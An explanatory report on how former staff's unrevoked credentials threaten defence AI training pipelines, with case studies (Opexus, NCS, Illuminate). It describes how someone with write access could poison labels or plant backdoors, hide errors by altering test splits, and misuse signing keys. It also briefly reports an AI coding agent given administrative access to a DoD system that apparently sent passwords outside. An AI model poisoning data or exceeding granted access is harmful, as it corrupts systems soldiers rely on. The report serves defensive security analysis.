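# Unrevoked credentials and training-data security in defence AI development

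## How staff get access to military training data, and how they lose it

The people who build AI systems for armed forces hold accounts, keys and tokens that let them change the data, code and models they work on. These are credentials, meaning anything a system accepts as proof that a user or program may enter. If a credential still works after its holder's right to use it has ended, the former employee, or anyone else who obtains it, can alter the material that later models learn from. There are publicly documented cases of related incidents in government databases, commercial AI development and ordinary office networks, but no known case of a departed employee altering the training data of a defence AI system.

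A model that finds vehicles in aerial video learns from examples. During training, a program gives it many images with the correct answers and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to those answers. Because the model learns what a truck looks like from the examples and not from written rules, a person who can change the examples can change what the model does. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model behaves wrongly. A poisoned model may make more mistakes, or it may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Data poisoning requires write access, which is permission to change or delete data rather than only read it.

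### From the camera to the trained model

Labelled drone video is a useful example because the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025) has built AI on it for almost a decade. Its best-known programme, Project Maven, began in 2017. According to the Modern War Institute, Maven initially aimed to automate the processing of video from surveillance aircraft. Analysts could not keep up with the volume. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from Maven's early days describes thousands of service members and contractors working on drone video. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the counts into spreadsheets, and most of the sensor data went unseen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, later took over the programme. The training-data pipeline is the chain of systems that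 collects, labels, stores and processes such video and feeds it to a model in training.

The drone and its ground station write the first files, which are the video and a record of when, where and with which sensor the aircraft took it. Aircrew, technicians and the software that copies recordings to an archive can all have write access at this point. A false time or place stays with the clip through every later stage, and if someone deletes the original, staff can no longer compare later copies with it. Some footage comes from outside the military. The Virginia company Enabled Intelligence is offering more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from the war in Ukraine to approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The company's chief executive did not disclose where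 the footage came from, so outsiders lack its provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, when and how.

Next, a labeller draws a box around an object in a video frame and picks a name for it from a list, such as "truck" or "bus". In Maven's first year, some of this work went to people outside the military. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent overhead imagery in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a firm that splits jobs into small tasks for online workers. An account executive at the firm confirmed that the workers did not know that they were working for Google or that the work was military.

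Specialist firms now do much of the labelling. NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling effort up to then. The contract is worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years and supports Maven among other programmes. Enabled Intelligence won it in 2025. Its partners on the contract include BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery firm Vantor and Whiteboard Federal, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Staff from several employers may therefore hold accounts on the same project. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also describes the agency's efforts to turn the observations that analysts record into labels and to pass more of their feedback to models. Under such a scheme, an analyst can influence what a model learns without using a labelling tool.

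A wrong label does not change the video, so someone watching the clip notices no problem, but a model trained with that label learns the wrong name for what the clip shows. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) calls changes to existing labels or input data "data manipulation", and calls adding new records without changing the old ones "data injection".

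Data engineers and storage administrators can alter or delete labelled clips in the file store. So can service accounts, which the Department of Defense defines as processes acting on behalf of authorised or privileged users. A typical example is a nightly program that copies new clips into the store. Every team that trains from the store receives the changes. Deleting clips can do harm because a model that has seen few examples of one type of vehicle will probably be poor at finding it. Experiments on data poisoning have found that altering a small number of records can also be enough to harm a model.

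Before training, further programs cut the video into frames, resize the images, drop duplicates and convert the labels into a common format. Software engineers and data scientists keep this code in a repository, a store that records each version. Someone with write access to the repository can change one line in the program that converts labels and alter every record that passes through it, even though on paper this access has little to do with data. Comparing the stored originals with their backups would not reveal the change. The same code often sets aside some of the examples for testing. A person who can change both the training and test examples can put the same error in both, so that the test does not detect it.

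*Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes the training environment from the standpoint of an IBM security tester who attacks clients' systems at their request. Data scientists write and launch training code in notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code. The code runs on rented cloud computers, the results go into a file store, and a registry tracks the models that are candidates for use. Notebooks and cloud machines can contain credentials for other systems, and many organisations automatically fetch updated code from the repository and run it. This evidence comes from commercial AI development, and defence networks may be stricter. But most machine learning environments have these parts, and a person with access to one part may gain access to the next. The Department of Defense classes changes to the learning process or to the model as logic corruption.

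Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Machine-learning engineers and automated release programs can usually replace these files without touching the training data. The DoD guide advises teams to keep models in a secure catalogue so that others can use them for different missions or adapt them to new tasks. This saves work, but an altered model in the catalogue can pass its fault to the models that other teams derive from it.

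Development continues after the first release. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find and choose targets. The corps worked with its suppliers in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they and the developers adjusted it. Not every cycle has to involve retraining, but when one does, developers add new footage and corrected labels to the old data. A record that someone altered months earlier then goes into each new model until somebody finds it. A change made a few weeks after an employee leaves could reach soldiers in the next release.

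### Who may enter, and what they may do there

Users must pass two checks to reach the data. Authentication establishes who the user is, for instance with a smart card and a PIN. Authorisation then determines what that user may do. The rules and mechanisms for authorisation are called access control, and large organisations usually base them on roles. For example, a labeller may add labels to assigned clips, a data engineer may move and replace clips, and a tester may only read them. When someone changes jobs, an administrator assigns them a new role without changing their user identity.

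Least privilege is the principle that each person or program should have only the access its task needs. The Department of Defense (DoD) lists it in the guide's tables of security priorities for AI development, alongside role-based access, separation of duties (no one person controls every step of a sensitive process) and dual authorisation (two people must approve certain changes). These measures limit what someone can do with a forgotten credential. A labeller's old login that gives access to 200 assigned clips is a much smaller problem than an administrator's old login that gives access to the whole archive. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), however, found that four DoD components and two contractors did not consistently apply security controls on their AI projects.

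Fast-moving projects make access harder to control. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies involved in developing the Maven Smart System, and her interviews suggested there could be as many as 70. The contractor ECS Federal added and removed companies as needs changed. It gave them virtual enclaves, separate compartments of one network, where it could share a dataset widely or restrict it. Company engineers also sat with soldiers during exercises and went on deployments with them. Probasco counts the rapid turnover among the reasons for the programme's success, and she may well be right. But account managers have to issue credentials each time a company joins and revoke them when it leaves. Some companies began work before their contracts were final, so contract dates don't reliably show who is on the project.

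Credentials come in several kinds, and they end in different ways. A password is something a person knows. A smart card contains a private key, which is a secret number that never leaves the card, and a certificate in which the issuer vouches that the key belongs to the cardholder. Programs present a token or an access key, which is a long string of characters. Many of these are bearer tokens, which give access to anyone who has the string. After a login, many systems also issue a session, a temporary pass that lets the user keep working without logging in again. Some teams share one username and password. The holder of a signing key uses it to attach a digital signature to data, not to gain access. The signature is a code that shows which key approved the data and that nobody has changed the data since.

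Revoking a former employee's access protects the integrity of data better than its confidentiality. Confidentiality fails when information reaches people who should not have it. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a former Army employee, who had worked for a special military unit until 2016, with passing classified information to a journalist between 2022 and 2025 (Sampson, 2026, *Former Army employee charged with leaking classified information to journalist*). If the allegation is true, the disclosures needed no working account, since a person can repeat what they remember. Integrity fails when someone changes data without authority or, under the definition that US intelligence agencies use and that appears in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), when a person or program changes it unexpectedly. A former employee needs access to change a dataset, and an administrator can close every route that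 would provide it. Closing those routes does not undo anything the person altered before leaving, or stop anything they set to run later.

### From the personnel decision to the last closed account

Offboarding is the set of steps an organisation takes when someone leaves, including ending their access. It begins with a resignation, a dismissal, the end of a contract or a move to another project. Someone then sets the date and hour at which the person's right to access ends. In a dismissal, this should be no later than the conversation in which the employee learns of it, because otherwise an angry person still has a working login.

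News of the departure then has to reach the people who control the systems. With contractors, it may have to pass from the employer to the main contractor and then to the government office that owns the data. The Department of Defense lists seven groups with essential roles in securing AI model development. Among them, project, data and system owners grant permissions, and cybersecurity teams help set up access controls. The list doesn't include personnel offices, which are often the first to know that someone is leaving. A system owner who isn't told of the departure has no reason to revoke that person's access, even if the law or the contract requires it.

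Once administrators know when a person's access should end, they need a list of every credential the person holds. The organisation's directory, its central register of users, lists some of them. The rest are harder to find because engineers create many tokens and keys for themselves during routine work, without recording them on any form.

An administrator then disables the person's main account in the directory, which is what people usually mean when they say that someone's access has ended. This blocks new logins on every system that checks the directory. Organisations sometimes miss even this step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a case, unrelated to AI, in which an intruder entered a government network through a former employee's account.

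Disabling a person's main account may not end all of their access. A session that is already open may last until it expires. A cloud store may accept an access key without checking the directory to see whether the person still works there. A shared password isn't tied to an individual account that can be disabled. Administrators also have to end open sessions, revoke the certificate on the smart card and collect the card, delete each token and key in the system that issued it, and change every shared password the person knew. They have to find the programs that run under the person's name and either stop them or move them to a new owner.

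An incident at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows why revoking a person's access may not be enough. The case comes from AI development, not defence, and the intruder was an outsider. According to the SANS Institute, the attacker obtained a key for a model provider's service and added their own login key to a researcher's machine at METR so they could return. When METR discovered this, it revoked all of the researcher's access and separately replaced every credential on the machine. If it had only revoked the researcher's access, any credentials that worked independently of the researcher's account would have stayed valid.

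Programs that act for a person can add to the credentials an administrator must revoke. In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a DoD production environment on an unclassified network. The contractor's credentials reportedly gave the agent administrative access for about two months. It could commit code and create cloud servers, and it appears to have sent passwords to an outside website, according to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. The contractor was still working at the time, and the report does not concern training data. But if an agent like this holds copies of its user's keys, an administrator who checks only the person's own accounts and devices will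 miss them.

In the last step, someone other than the administrator who closed the accounts confirms that each credential on the list fails and searches the logs for any use after the departure date.

The Department of Defense (DoD) guidance for AI covers these steps unevenly. Its tables list disabling accounts as a control for both the development and the use of AI models. For development, they include a control on staff who transfer to other work, but no table includes the matching control on staff who leave. Controls on group logins and on the expiry of stored credentials appear under deployment and use, but not under development, where most training happens. The tables are advice on priorities, and the general DoD baseline of security controls still applies, which narrows the gap. However, a team that worked from the AI tables alone could overlook the missing controls.

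### An invented example: the departing engineer

Suppose an engineer at a subcontractor helps train a model to recognise vehicles in drone video. The engineer resigns on good terms and holds six credentials on the last day. That day, the company's administrator disables the engineer's network account and records offboarding as complete.

| Credential | What its holder can change | What has to be done to end it |
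|---|---|---|
| Network account | Files on the company's project drives | Disable the account and end open sessions |
| Smart card | Whatever the engineer's role allows in the government training environment | Revoke the certificate, remove the role, collect the card |
| Code-repository token | The processing code, and through it every record the code handles | Delete the token in the repository and close the repository account |
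| Cloud storage key | Stored video and labels | Deactivate the key and give a new one to the programs that used it |
| Shared labelling login | Labels, under a name that many people use | Change the password, end open sessions and tell the remaining users |
| Signing key | Nothing by itself, but it can make altered data look approved | Stop accepting signatures from the key after a stated date |

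Only the first row is finished. The smart card belongs to the government's system, so the subcontractor's administrator cannot revoke it, and someone must message the government office to have it revoked. The engineer created the repository token eight months ago for a nightly script, and the token has no expiry date. The cloud storage key is in a notebook and on two training machines. If an administrator deactivates the key without warning, the nightly copy of new footage stops, which is one reason busy teams put off revoking access.

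The labelling login also makes changes hard to trace, because thirty people share it and the log records them all under one name. If a label changes on the following Tuesday, nobody can tell from the log whether a current labeller or the former engineer changed it. Individual accounts would solve both problems, but someone would have to manage thirty of them.

The signing key needs the most thought. The engineer used it to approve finished batches of data, and the training program refuses any batch without a valid signature. If the team rejects everything the key ever signed, it throws out months of good data. If the team keeps accepting the key, someone who holds both the signing key and the storage key can alter a batch, sign it again and pass the check. The team has to set a cut-off date after which it rejects the key's signatures. It also has to keep a trustworthy record of when each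 signature was made, because the holder of a key can put a false date on a new signature.

Even if the engineer means no harm, a thief who finds the storage key in a backup of an old laptop could change the archive just as the engineer could. If the team noticed after a month and deactivated the key, that would stop further changes but would not undo earlier ones. The team would still have to compare the archive with a copy from before that Friday and, if it found differences it could not explain, retrain every model built from the archive since then.

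## Opexus: dismissed contractors who deleted 96 government databases

On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a software company in Washington, D.C., dismissed two of its engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in a video meeting. It cut off Sohaib's access at about the time it told him, but left Muneeb's account open. Over the next hour Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of US government records. The case involved ordinary government IT, and the databases held case files, not AI data.

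Opexus sells one program for managing audits and investigations and another for handling requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). More than 45 federal agencies were customers. Some kept their data on their own servers, others on Opexus's in Ashburn, Virginia. The brothers' work covered several agencies, including the DoD, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg News investigation.

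### The afternoon of 18 February

Prosecutors set out the sequence in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). All the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account. It also deactivates his virtual private network, the encrypted connection that remote staff use. |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to reach the company network and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected. |
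| 4:56 pm | Muneeb opens an agency's database, blocks other users from connecting or making changes, and gives the command to delete it. |
| 4:58 pm | He deletes a database that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using. |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs on database servers after deleting databases. |
| 5:14 pm | Sohaib says aloud that the authorities will probably raid the place. Muneeb answers that he will clean up. |
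| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear all event and application logs from a Windows server. |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end. |
| 6:22 to 6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work, from his company laptop to a USB drive. |

By this account the deletions took 56 minutes, but *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, a Justice Department press release about Sohaib's trial, gives the duration as "several hours". The indictment gives start and end times, so 56 minutes is probably the better figure. The longer one may include what the brothers did later that evening.

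Accounts also differ on when the deletions began and how many there were. Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm hired to investigate, found that Muneeb started deleting databases while still in the meeting with human resources, Claims Journal reports. Prosecutors put the first deletion about six minutes after the dismissal. Both can be right if the meeting continued after the brothers were told they were dismissed. Mandiant counted just over 30 deleted databases, while prosecutors counted 96, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

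The brothers still had equipment after that day. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb tried at least three times on 20 February to get into a DHS-owned laptop. The next day an accomplice wiped both men's company laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. On 24 February Muneeb drove to Texas with an identity card issued by a federal agency. The Justice Department does not allege that the card still worked.

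### What had gone wrong before the meeting

Both brothers had been to prison for hacking. In 2015 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into computers, including a government one. Muneeb had stolen thousands of credit card numbers from a cosmetics company. Sohaib, then an IT support contractor at the State Department, had taken passport and visa information about people he knew and about a federal agent who was investigating him. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months, and Sohaib to two years.

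Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. The company says it checked both men's backgrounds but has conceded that "additional diligence should have been applied", as quoted in a letter from the Senate Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee (2026). Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him expecting him to receive certain security clearances. He said the clearances never came and the company kept moving him from task to task.

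The convictions came to light when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The job would have given him access to sensitive financial data, so the FDIC ran its own check. Its officials then warned Opexus's chief information security officer about both brothers. The Justice Department attributes the dismissals to the discovery of Sohaib's record, while Information Age attributes them to a password he had looked up for his brother. In either case, Opexus chose when to hold the meeting and could have listed both men's credentials beforehand.

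On 1 February, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib queried the database and gave him the password in plain text. It was then used to open that person's email account without permission.

An engineer with access to a database should not be able to do this. A well-designed system stores only a hash of each password, a short code that is computed from the password and changes if the password does. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who reads the database sees only the hashes. They can still try to guess weak passwords by hashing likely ones, but they cannot look up a particular person's password.

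Prosecutors allege that Muneeb transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to computers he controlled, and kept copies on a laptop, a phone, an external drive and a cloud account. They do not date the transfer, but he most likely made it while he still worked there, since the passwords came from inside the network. They also allege that he wrote programs to try the passwords on a hotel chain's website, and that he got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. The alleged fraud ran until his arrest in December 2025, almost ten months after Opexus dismissed him.

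Closing Muneeb's own account would not have secured these passwords, because they belonged to members of the public who had reused them elsewhere. An organisation that dismisses someone with this kind of access must therefore also identify any other people's credentials that person could read and have them changed.

### What Opexus recovered, and what it changed

Opexus recovered much but not all of the data. The best evidence is a letter from the National Archives (2025) to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The letter recorded that Opexus had restored its databases from a backup made on 14 February. Anything GSA staff had entered between that backup and the deletion was permanently lost, as were the system's audit logs. The documents that GSA had gathered to answer requests survived because the originals were in other systems.

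The Peace Corps asked everyone who had submitted a FOIA request on Tuesday, February 18th to send it again (*ALERT TO OUR FOIA REQUESTERS REGARDING REQUESTS SUBMIITTED TUESDAY, FEBRUARY 18TH*). The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lost four requests. Its staff could rebuild them from memory and related documents because the board receives few requests, according to a letter by Fischer (2025), the government's acting chief records officer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviewed its records and told the National Archives (2025) that it had lost none, but prosecutors also accuse Muneeb of stealing copies of IRS data, including tax information on at least 450 people.

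Opexus's first explanations to its customers were incomplete. In late February it blamed the outages on deletions by "two disgruntled employees", and it told agencies in one email that there was no evidence the two had taken sensitive customer information. Mandiant then found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files to a USB drive. Security staff at one affected agency wrote that the contradiction raised serious concerns about the company's integrity, Claims Journal reports. They also compared the brothers' methods to those of foreign governments' hackers, which seems overstated, since Muneeb used access that Opexus had given him and had to ask an AI tool how to clear the logs.

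Opexus acknowledged in its own report on the causes that the brothers had kept administrative access during offboarding. After the arrests, a spokesperson said the company had learned a great deal and had taken "meaningful steps" to strengthen security, according to Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025). Opexus told GSA that it had improved its onboarding and offboarding to detect, prevent and isolate a similar threat, and that it had also improved its logging. None of this is detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

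In February 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate HELP Committee, asked Opexus why it had not ended both employees' access immediately and what safeguards had limited deletion. Answers were due by 24 February, and no reply appears to be public. In March, a plaintiff filed a proposed class action over the breach. The plaintiff alleges that Opexus left the brothers' access in place even after it knew of their records, according to *Government Contractor Opexus Hit with Class Action Lawsuit*. No court has yet tested that claim.

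### The prosecutions

Both brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025. Federal agents arrested them on 3 December that year. Sohaib then faced at most six years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, but a second indictment in January 2026 added charges against both brothers.

Their cases separated on 15 April 2026, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). During a break in a hearing, the court let the brothers talk to each other, and afterwards both said they wanted to plead guilty. The judge questioned Muneeb first and accepted his plea. Sohaib then answered most of the same questions under oath, but said "no" when asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, and the judge stopped. Sohaib had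 already signed a statement of facts as part of the plea agreement, and the court allowed prosecutors to use it against him at trial. By then he was representing himself.

On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 9 September, but that date seems to have moved. The Justice Department's page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists only one upcoming hearing, a sentencing on 16 December 2026, and does not specify which brother it is for. No public report of a sentence for Sohaib had appeared by early December.

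Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, but has since tried to withdraw the plea. Sims reported in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he had been writing to the court by hand from prison, calling his lawyer ineffective and asking to represent himself. No ruling on the request is known, and the July version of the victims' page still records the guilty plea. No sentence had been reported for him either by early December. Because he has not been tried, many of the details about him remain the prosecutors' account.

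### Which control would have stopped which step

Revoking both brothers' access at the same time would have prevented the deletions. Opexus evidently knew how to revoke access, because it revoked Sohaib's. Muneeb made his last deletion about an hour after his dismissal. That is very short compared with cases in which former employees' accounts stayed open for months, but he needed only six minutes to begin. Disabling his account might not have been enough, though. He told his brother that he was *still* connected, so he may have been using a session opened before the meeting.

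That evening, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to reach the databases. He had an obvious motive to embarrass the company, and the FBI widened its inquiry to find out whether he was right. If he was, Opexus would also have had to change the shared password before the meeting.

A rule that a second person must approve the deletion of a database would have stopped Muneeb even with his account open, provided that the servers enforced the rule and he could not switch it off. The rule would rarely delay work, since staff seldom need to delete a live database in a hurry. But the choice of approver matters, because Muneeb's twin was also a colleague until that afternoon and might have approved his request.

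Backups limit the loss from a deletion, but they have to be separate, so that an account that can delete the data cannot also delete the copies. GSA recovered its databases, so at least one set of backups at Opexus must have survived. The newest copy was four days old; a nightly backup would have reduced GSA's loss to less than a day's work.

None of these controls would necessarily have stopped Muneeb from copying the 1,805 EEOC files from the laptop he was using. If the files were already on it, cutting off the network would have made no difference. To prevent the copying, Opexus needed to lock the laptop remotely or block USB drives. To preserve the audit logs, it needed to send each entry to a separate machine as the system wrote it, ideally to an append-only log, which people can add to but cannot alter unnoticed. Storing passwords as hashes would have prevented the password lookup on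 1 February.

### What carries over to training data

These were case-management databases, so any lesson for training data is an inference. Revoking credentials is the safeguard that carries over best, because a person who cannot log in can neither delete a database nor change a training label.

The other controls are less useful against small edits. The deletions at Opexus caused an outage, and agencies soon asked why their software had stopped working. If Muneeb had spent the same 56 minutes changing dates in a few hundred records, the software would have kept running, and the first person to notice might have been a clerk who happened to remember a case. Similarly, a missing folder of drone video would probably halt the next training run or at least change the count of clips, but if someone relabelled a few hundred trucks as buses, the count would stay the same and training would finish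 normally.

Restoring a backup also depends on knowing when the damage happened. Opexus knew the day of the deletions, so it could go back to the last copy made before them. If an edit goes unnoticed for three months, every backup from those months contains it, and a team that keeps copies for only 30 days no longer has a clean one.

Approval by a second person is harder to apply as well. Deleting a database is rare, but labellers change records all day as part of their job, too often for a second person to review every change. A team could instead require approval for bulk changes, or for each finished batch before it goes into training, though a reviewer who checks only a sample of a batch could easily miss a few altered labels. The team would then depend on its logs to find out who changed what, and at GSA the audit logs disappeared along with the data.

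## Former employees' accounts that still worked months later

Muneeb Akhter's account at Opexus kept working for about an hour after his job ended. Other organisations have left credentials working for months or years, which gives a former employee time to log back in and a stranger time to find the password or key. The three cases here come from ordinary IT, and none involved AI training data.

### NCS: a dismissed employee returns

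NCS, an IT services company in Singapore, ended Kandula Nagaraju's contract in October 2022 for poor performance. His last day was 16 November. He had worked in a team of 20 that managed a system of about 180 virtual servers (simulated computers that share physical machines) for testing new software before launch. He thought he had done good work and was upset to lose the job, according to CNA's *Fired employee accessed company's computer test system and deleted servers* (2024). With no other job in Singapore, he went back to India.

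From India he logged in to the test system six times between 6 and 17 January 2023, starting 51 days after his last day. In February he returned to Singapore for a new job, rented a room with a former NCS colleague and logged in once more, on 23 February, over the colleague's Wi-Fi. After looking up examples on Google, he wrote short programs during these sessions and tested whether they could delete servers. In March he logged in 13 times, and on 18 and 19 March he ran a program that deleted the servers one by one.

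Those two days were a Saturday and a Sunday, which may be why nobody intervened. On Monday the team could not reach the system, tried to repair it and found that the servers were gone. NCS gave the police the IP addresses the intruder had used, and officers found the deletion program on Nagaraju's laptop. The company lost S$917,832 (about US$678,000). In June 2024 a court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in jail for unauthorised access to computer material.

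It is still unclear why he could log in. TechRadar's *Ex-employee of major South-East Asian IT firm jailed* blames colleagues and superiors for leaving his credentials active, but TechRadar took the story from another outlet. CNA, which drew on court documents, reports only that he used "the administrator login credentials". These may have been for his own account or for one the whole team shared, which he could have kept using until NCS changed the password.

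NCS also had ten weeks to notice him between his first return and the deletion. With individual accounts, comparing the login records with a current staff list would have revealed the name of someone who had left. The name on a shared login would have looked normal, but a connection from India might still have looked unusual.

*Insider threat* (Dissent, 2024), a post on DataBreaches.net, suggests that NCS may not have worried much about a separate test system that held no sensitive data. A team could make the same mistake with unclassified training images. It may protect them lightly because a stranger who read them would do little harm, even though a stranger who changed them could do a great deal.

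### A US state government: a stranger uses a leaked password

In February 2024 CISA published an advisory, *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, about an intrusion at an unnamed state government organisation. The organisation learned of the intrusion when documents describing its users and computers appeared on a dark-web site that brokers stolen data. According to the advisory, the intruder had entered through the account of a former employee with administrator privileges. The organisation confirmed that it had not disabled the account immediately after the person left. CISA does not say how long the delay was.

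The former employee probably had no part in the intrusion. The account's login details had appeared in publicly available collections of leaked credentials, so the intruder most likely got them from an earlier breach elsewhere. The leaked password was enough to log in because the account lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a security key.

The old account gave access to two servers. One was a copy of the former employee's workstation, and the other held shared documents. The document server also held a second administrator's credentials, and the intruder probably found them there. This second account had administrator rights over both the office network and the organisation's cloud systems. The intruder used the two accounts to explore the office network and collect lists of its users, computers and the trust relationships between its parts.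 The recorded queries took 73 seconds, and CISA believes they produced the files that went on sale.

CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved into the cloud, where the organisation kept its sensitive systems. The second account could have made that possible, so the intruder's aims may explain the outcome more than the organisation's defences do. CISA believes the intruder wanted to sell the documents for profit. Someone who wanted to alter data would have had reason to continue into the cloud.

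The organisation disabled the old account, took the two servers offline and removed the second account's administrator rights. It also reset every user's password and turned on multifactor authentication for all administrators. CISA recommends that other organisations:

- remove accounts they no longer need, starting with those that have high privileges;
- give administrators separate accounts for the office network and the cloud, so that one stolen login does not open both;
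- keep passwords in a credential manager and not in files on a server;
- grant administrator rights only for as long as a task takes;
- require multifactor authentication of a kind that fake login pages cannot defeat.

The first measure would have kept the intruder out of the old account, while the others limit what an intruder can do with an account that someone forgot to disable.

### Illuminate Education: a key that worked for more than three years

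Illuminate Education sells software that US schools use to record attendance, grades and behaviour. In late December 2021, an intruder got into its cloud storage with a former administrator's access key. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the administrator left in April 2018. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the year as 2017. On either date, the key still worked more than three and a half years later. Illuminate settled with both authorities without admitting or denying their allegations.

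The intruder had five stolen keys and tried them over two days. The fifth belonged to the former employee and had enough privileges to open the part of the cloud that held student data, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Illuminate never found out how the intruder got the keys. Programmers had written three of them into source code, and older versions of that code were still in an online repository, but the company found no evidence that anyone had broken into the repository.

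The intruder then used the old key to create a new user that had similar powers and could get around multifactor authentication. As in the METR intrusion, revoking the original access would no longer have been enough to keep the intruder out. Over the following days the intruder changed network security settings, reset database passwords, copied 787 database backups and deleted some of the databases. The backups held personal information on more than 10.1 million students. Illuminate kept its live and backup databases in the same part of the network, and California alleges that the intruder deleted data from both.

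A monitoring tool flagged 44 unusual events between 27 December and 2 January, but nobody at Illuminate looked at its findings. Staff noticed the intruder only on 8 January, when the deletions took down several of the company's websites. They identified the stolen credentials and cut off access within hours. If the intruder had only copied backups or changed a few records, the websites would probably have stayed up. California accuses Illuminate of letting the intruder modify medical data, but the state's account describes only copying and deletion.

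Illuminate's contracts with New York school districts required it to remove dismissed employees' accounts automatically. A security consultant also warned it in 2020 and 2021 about inactive accounts and passwords that never expired. The FTC treats those warnings as having alerted Illuminate to the weakness. But New York's more specific findings show that the consultant had examined an internal server, not the cloud, so cleaning up that server might still have left the old key in place.

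In November 2025 the company agreed to pay $5.1 million to three states. California received $3.25 million, New York $1.7 million and Connecticut $150,000, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). New York's share equals one dollar per affected student in the state.

The settlements set different deadlines for ending a leaver's access. New York requires Illuminate to end it "promptly". The California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* allows 24 hours, while the FTC's *Decision and Order*, a separate federal settlement, allows 30 days. Even 24 hours would have been far too long at Opexus. California also requires Illuminate to compare its list of leavers with its user accounts at least every quarter. In a case like Illuminate's, this comparison is probably more useful than the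 deadline because it catches forgotten accounts. If Illuminate had run such a check on its cloud keys in 2018, it should have found the former employee's key within months.

### How the three cases compare

| | NCS | State government | Illuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the credential | The former employee | An unidentified outsider | An unidentified outsider |
| Time since departure | 51 days at the first login, four months at the deletion | Not disclosed | More than three and a half years |
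| Privileges | Administrator of a test system | Administrator, then a second account with wider rights | Highest administrator level for the product |
| How the organisation found out | Staff could not reach the system | Documents appeared for sale | Websites went down |
| Main harm | 180 servers deleted, S$917,832 lost | Lists of users and computers offered for sale | Data on 10.1 million students stolen, databases deleted |

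None of the three organisations noticed the login itself. Each found out from damage or from stolen goods.

All three credentials had administrator privileges, which suggests that a team with little time should start with administrator accounts. The absence of ordinary accounts from these examples doesn't mean they are safe, because an intruder with fewer privileges does less visible damage and is less likely to end up in a court case or an advisory.

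As far as anyone knows, the leaver's mood was irrelevant in every case except NCS. Many managers would still worry most about someone who leaves angry, which makes sense for a case like NCS. But a team that hurries to revoke access only when it dismisses someone leaves the keys of everyone who left on good terms still working. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the stranger with the leaked password, but it might not have stopped Nagaraju if he had kept a working second factor.

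### How often former staff keep access

The best figures come from inspectors general, the independent auditors of US government agencies, who compare lists of departed staff with the accounts that still work. Companies that sell access-management software also publish surveys, but they gain from alarming results, and surveys usually rely on what respondents believe about their accounts rather than on an audit.

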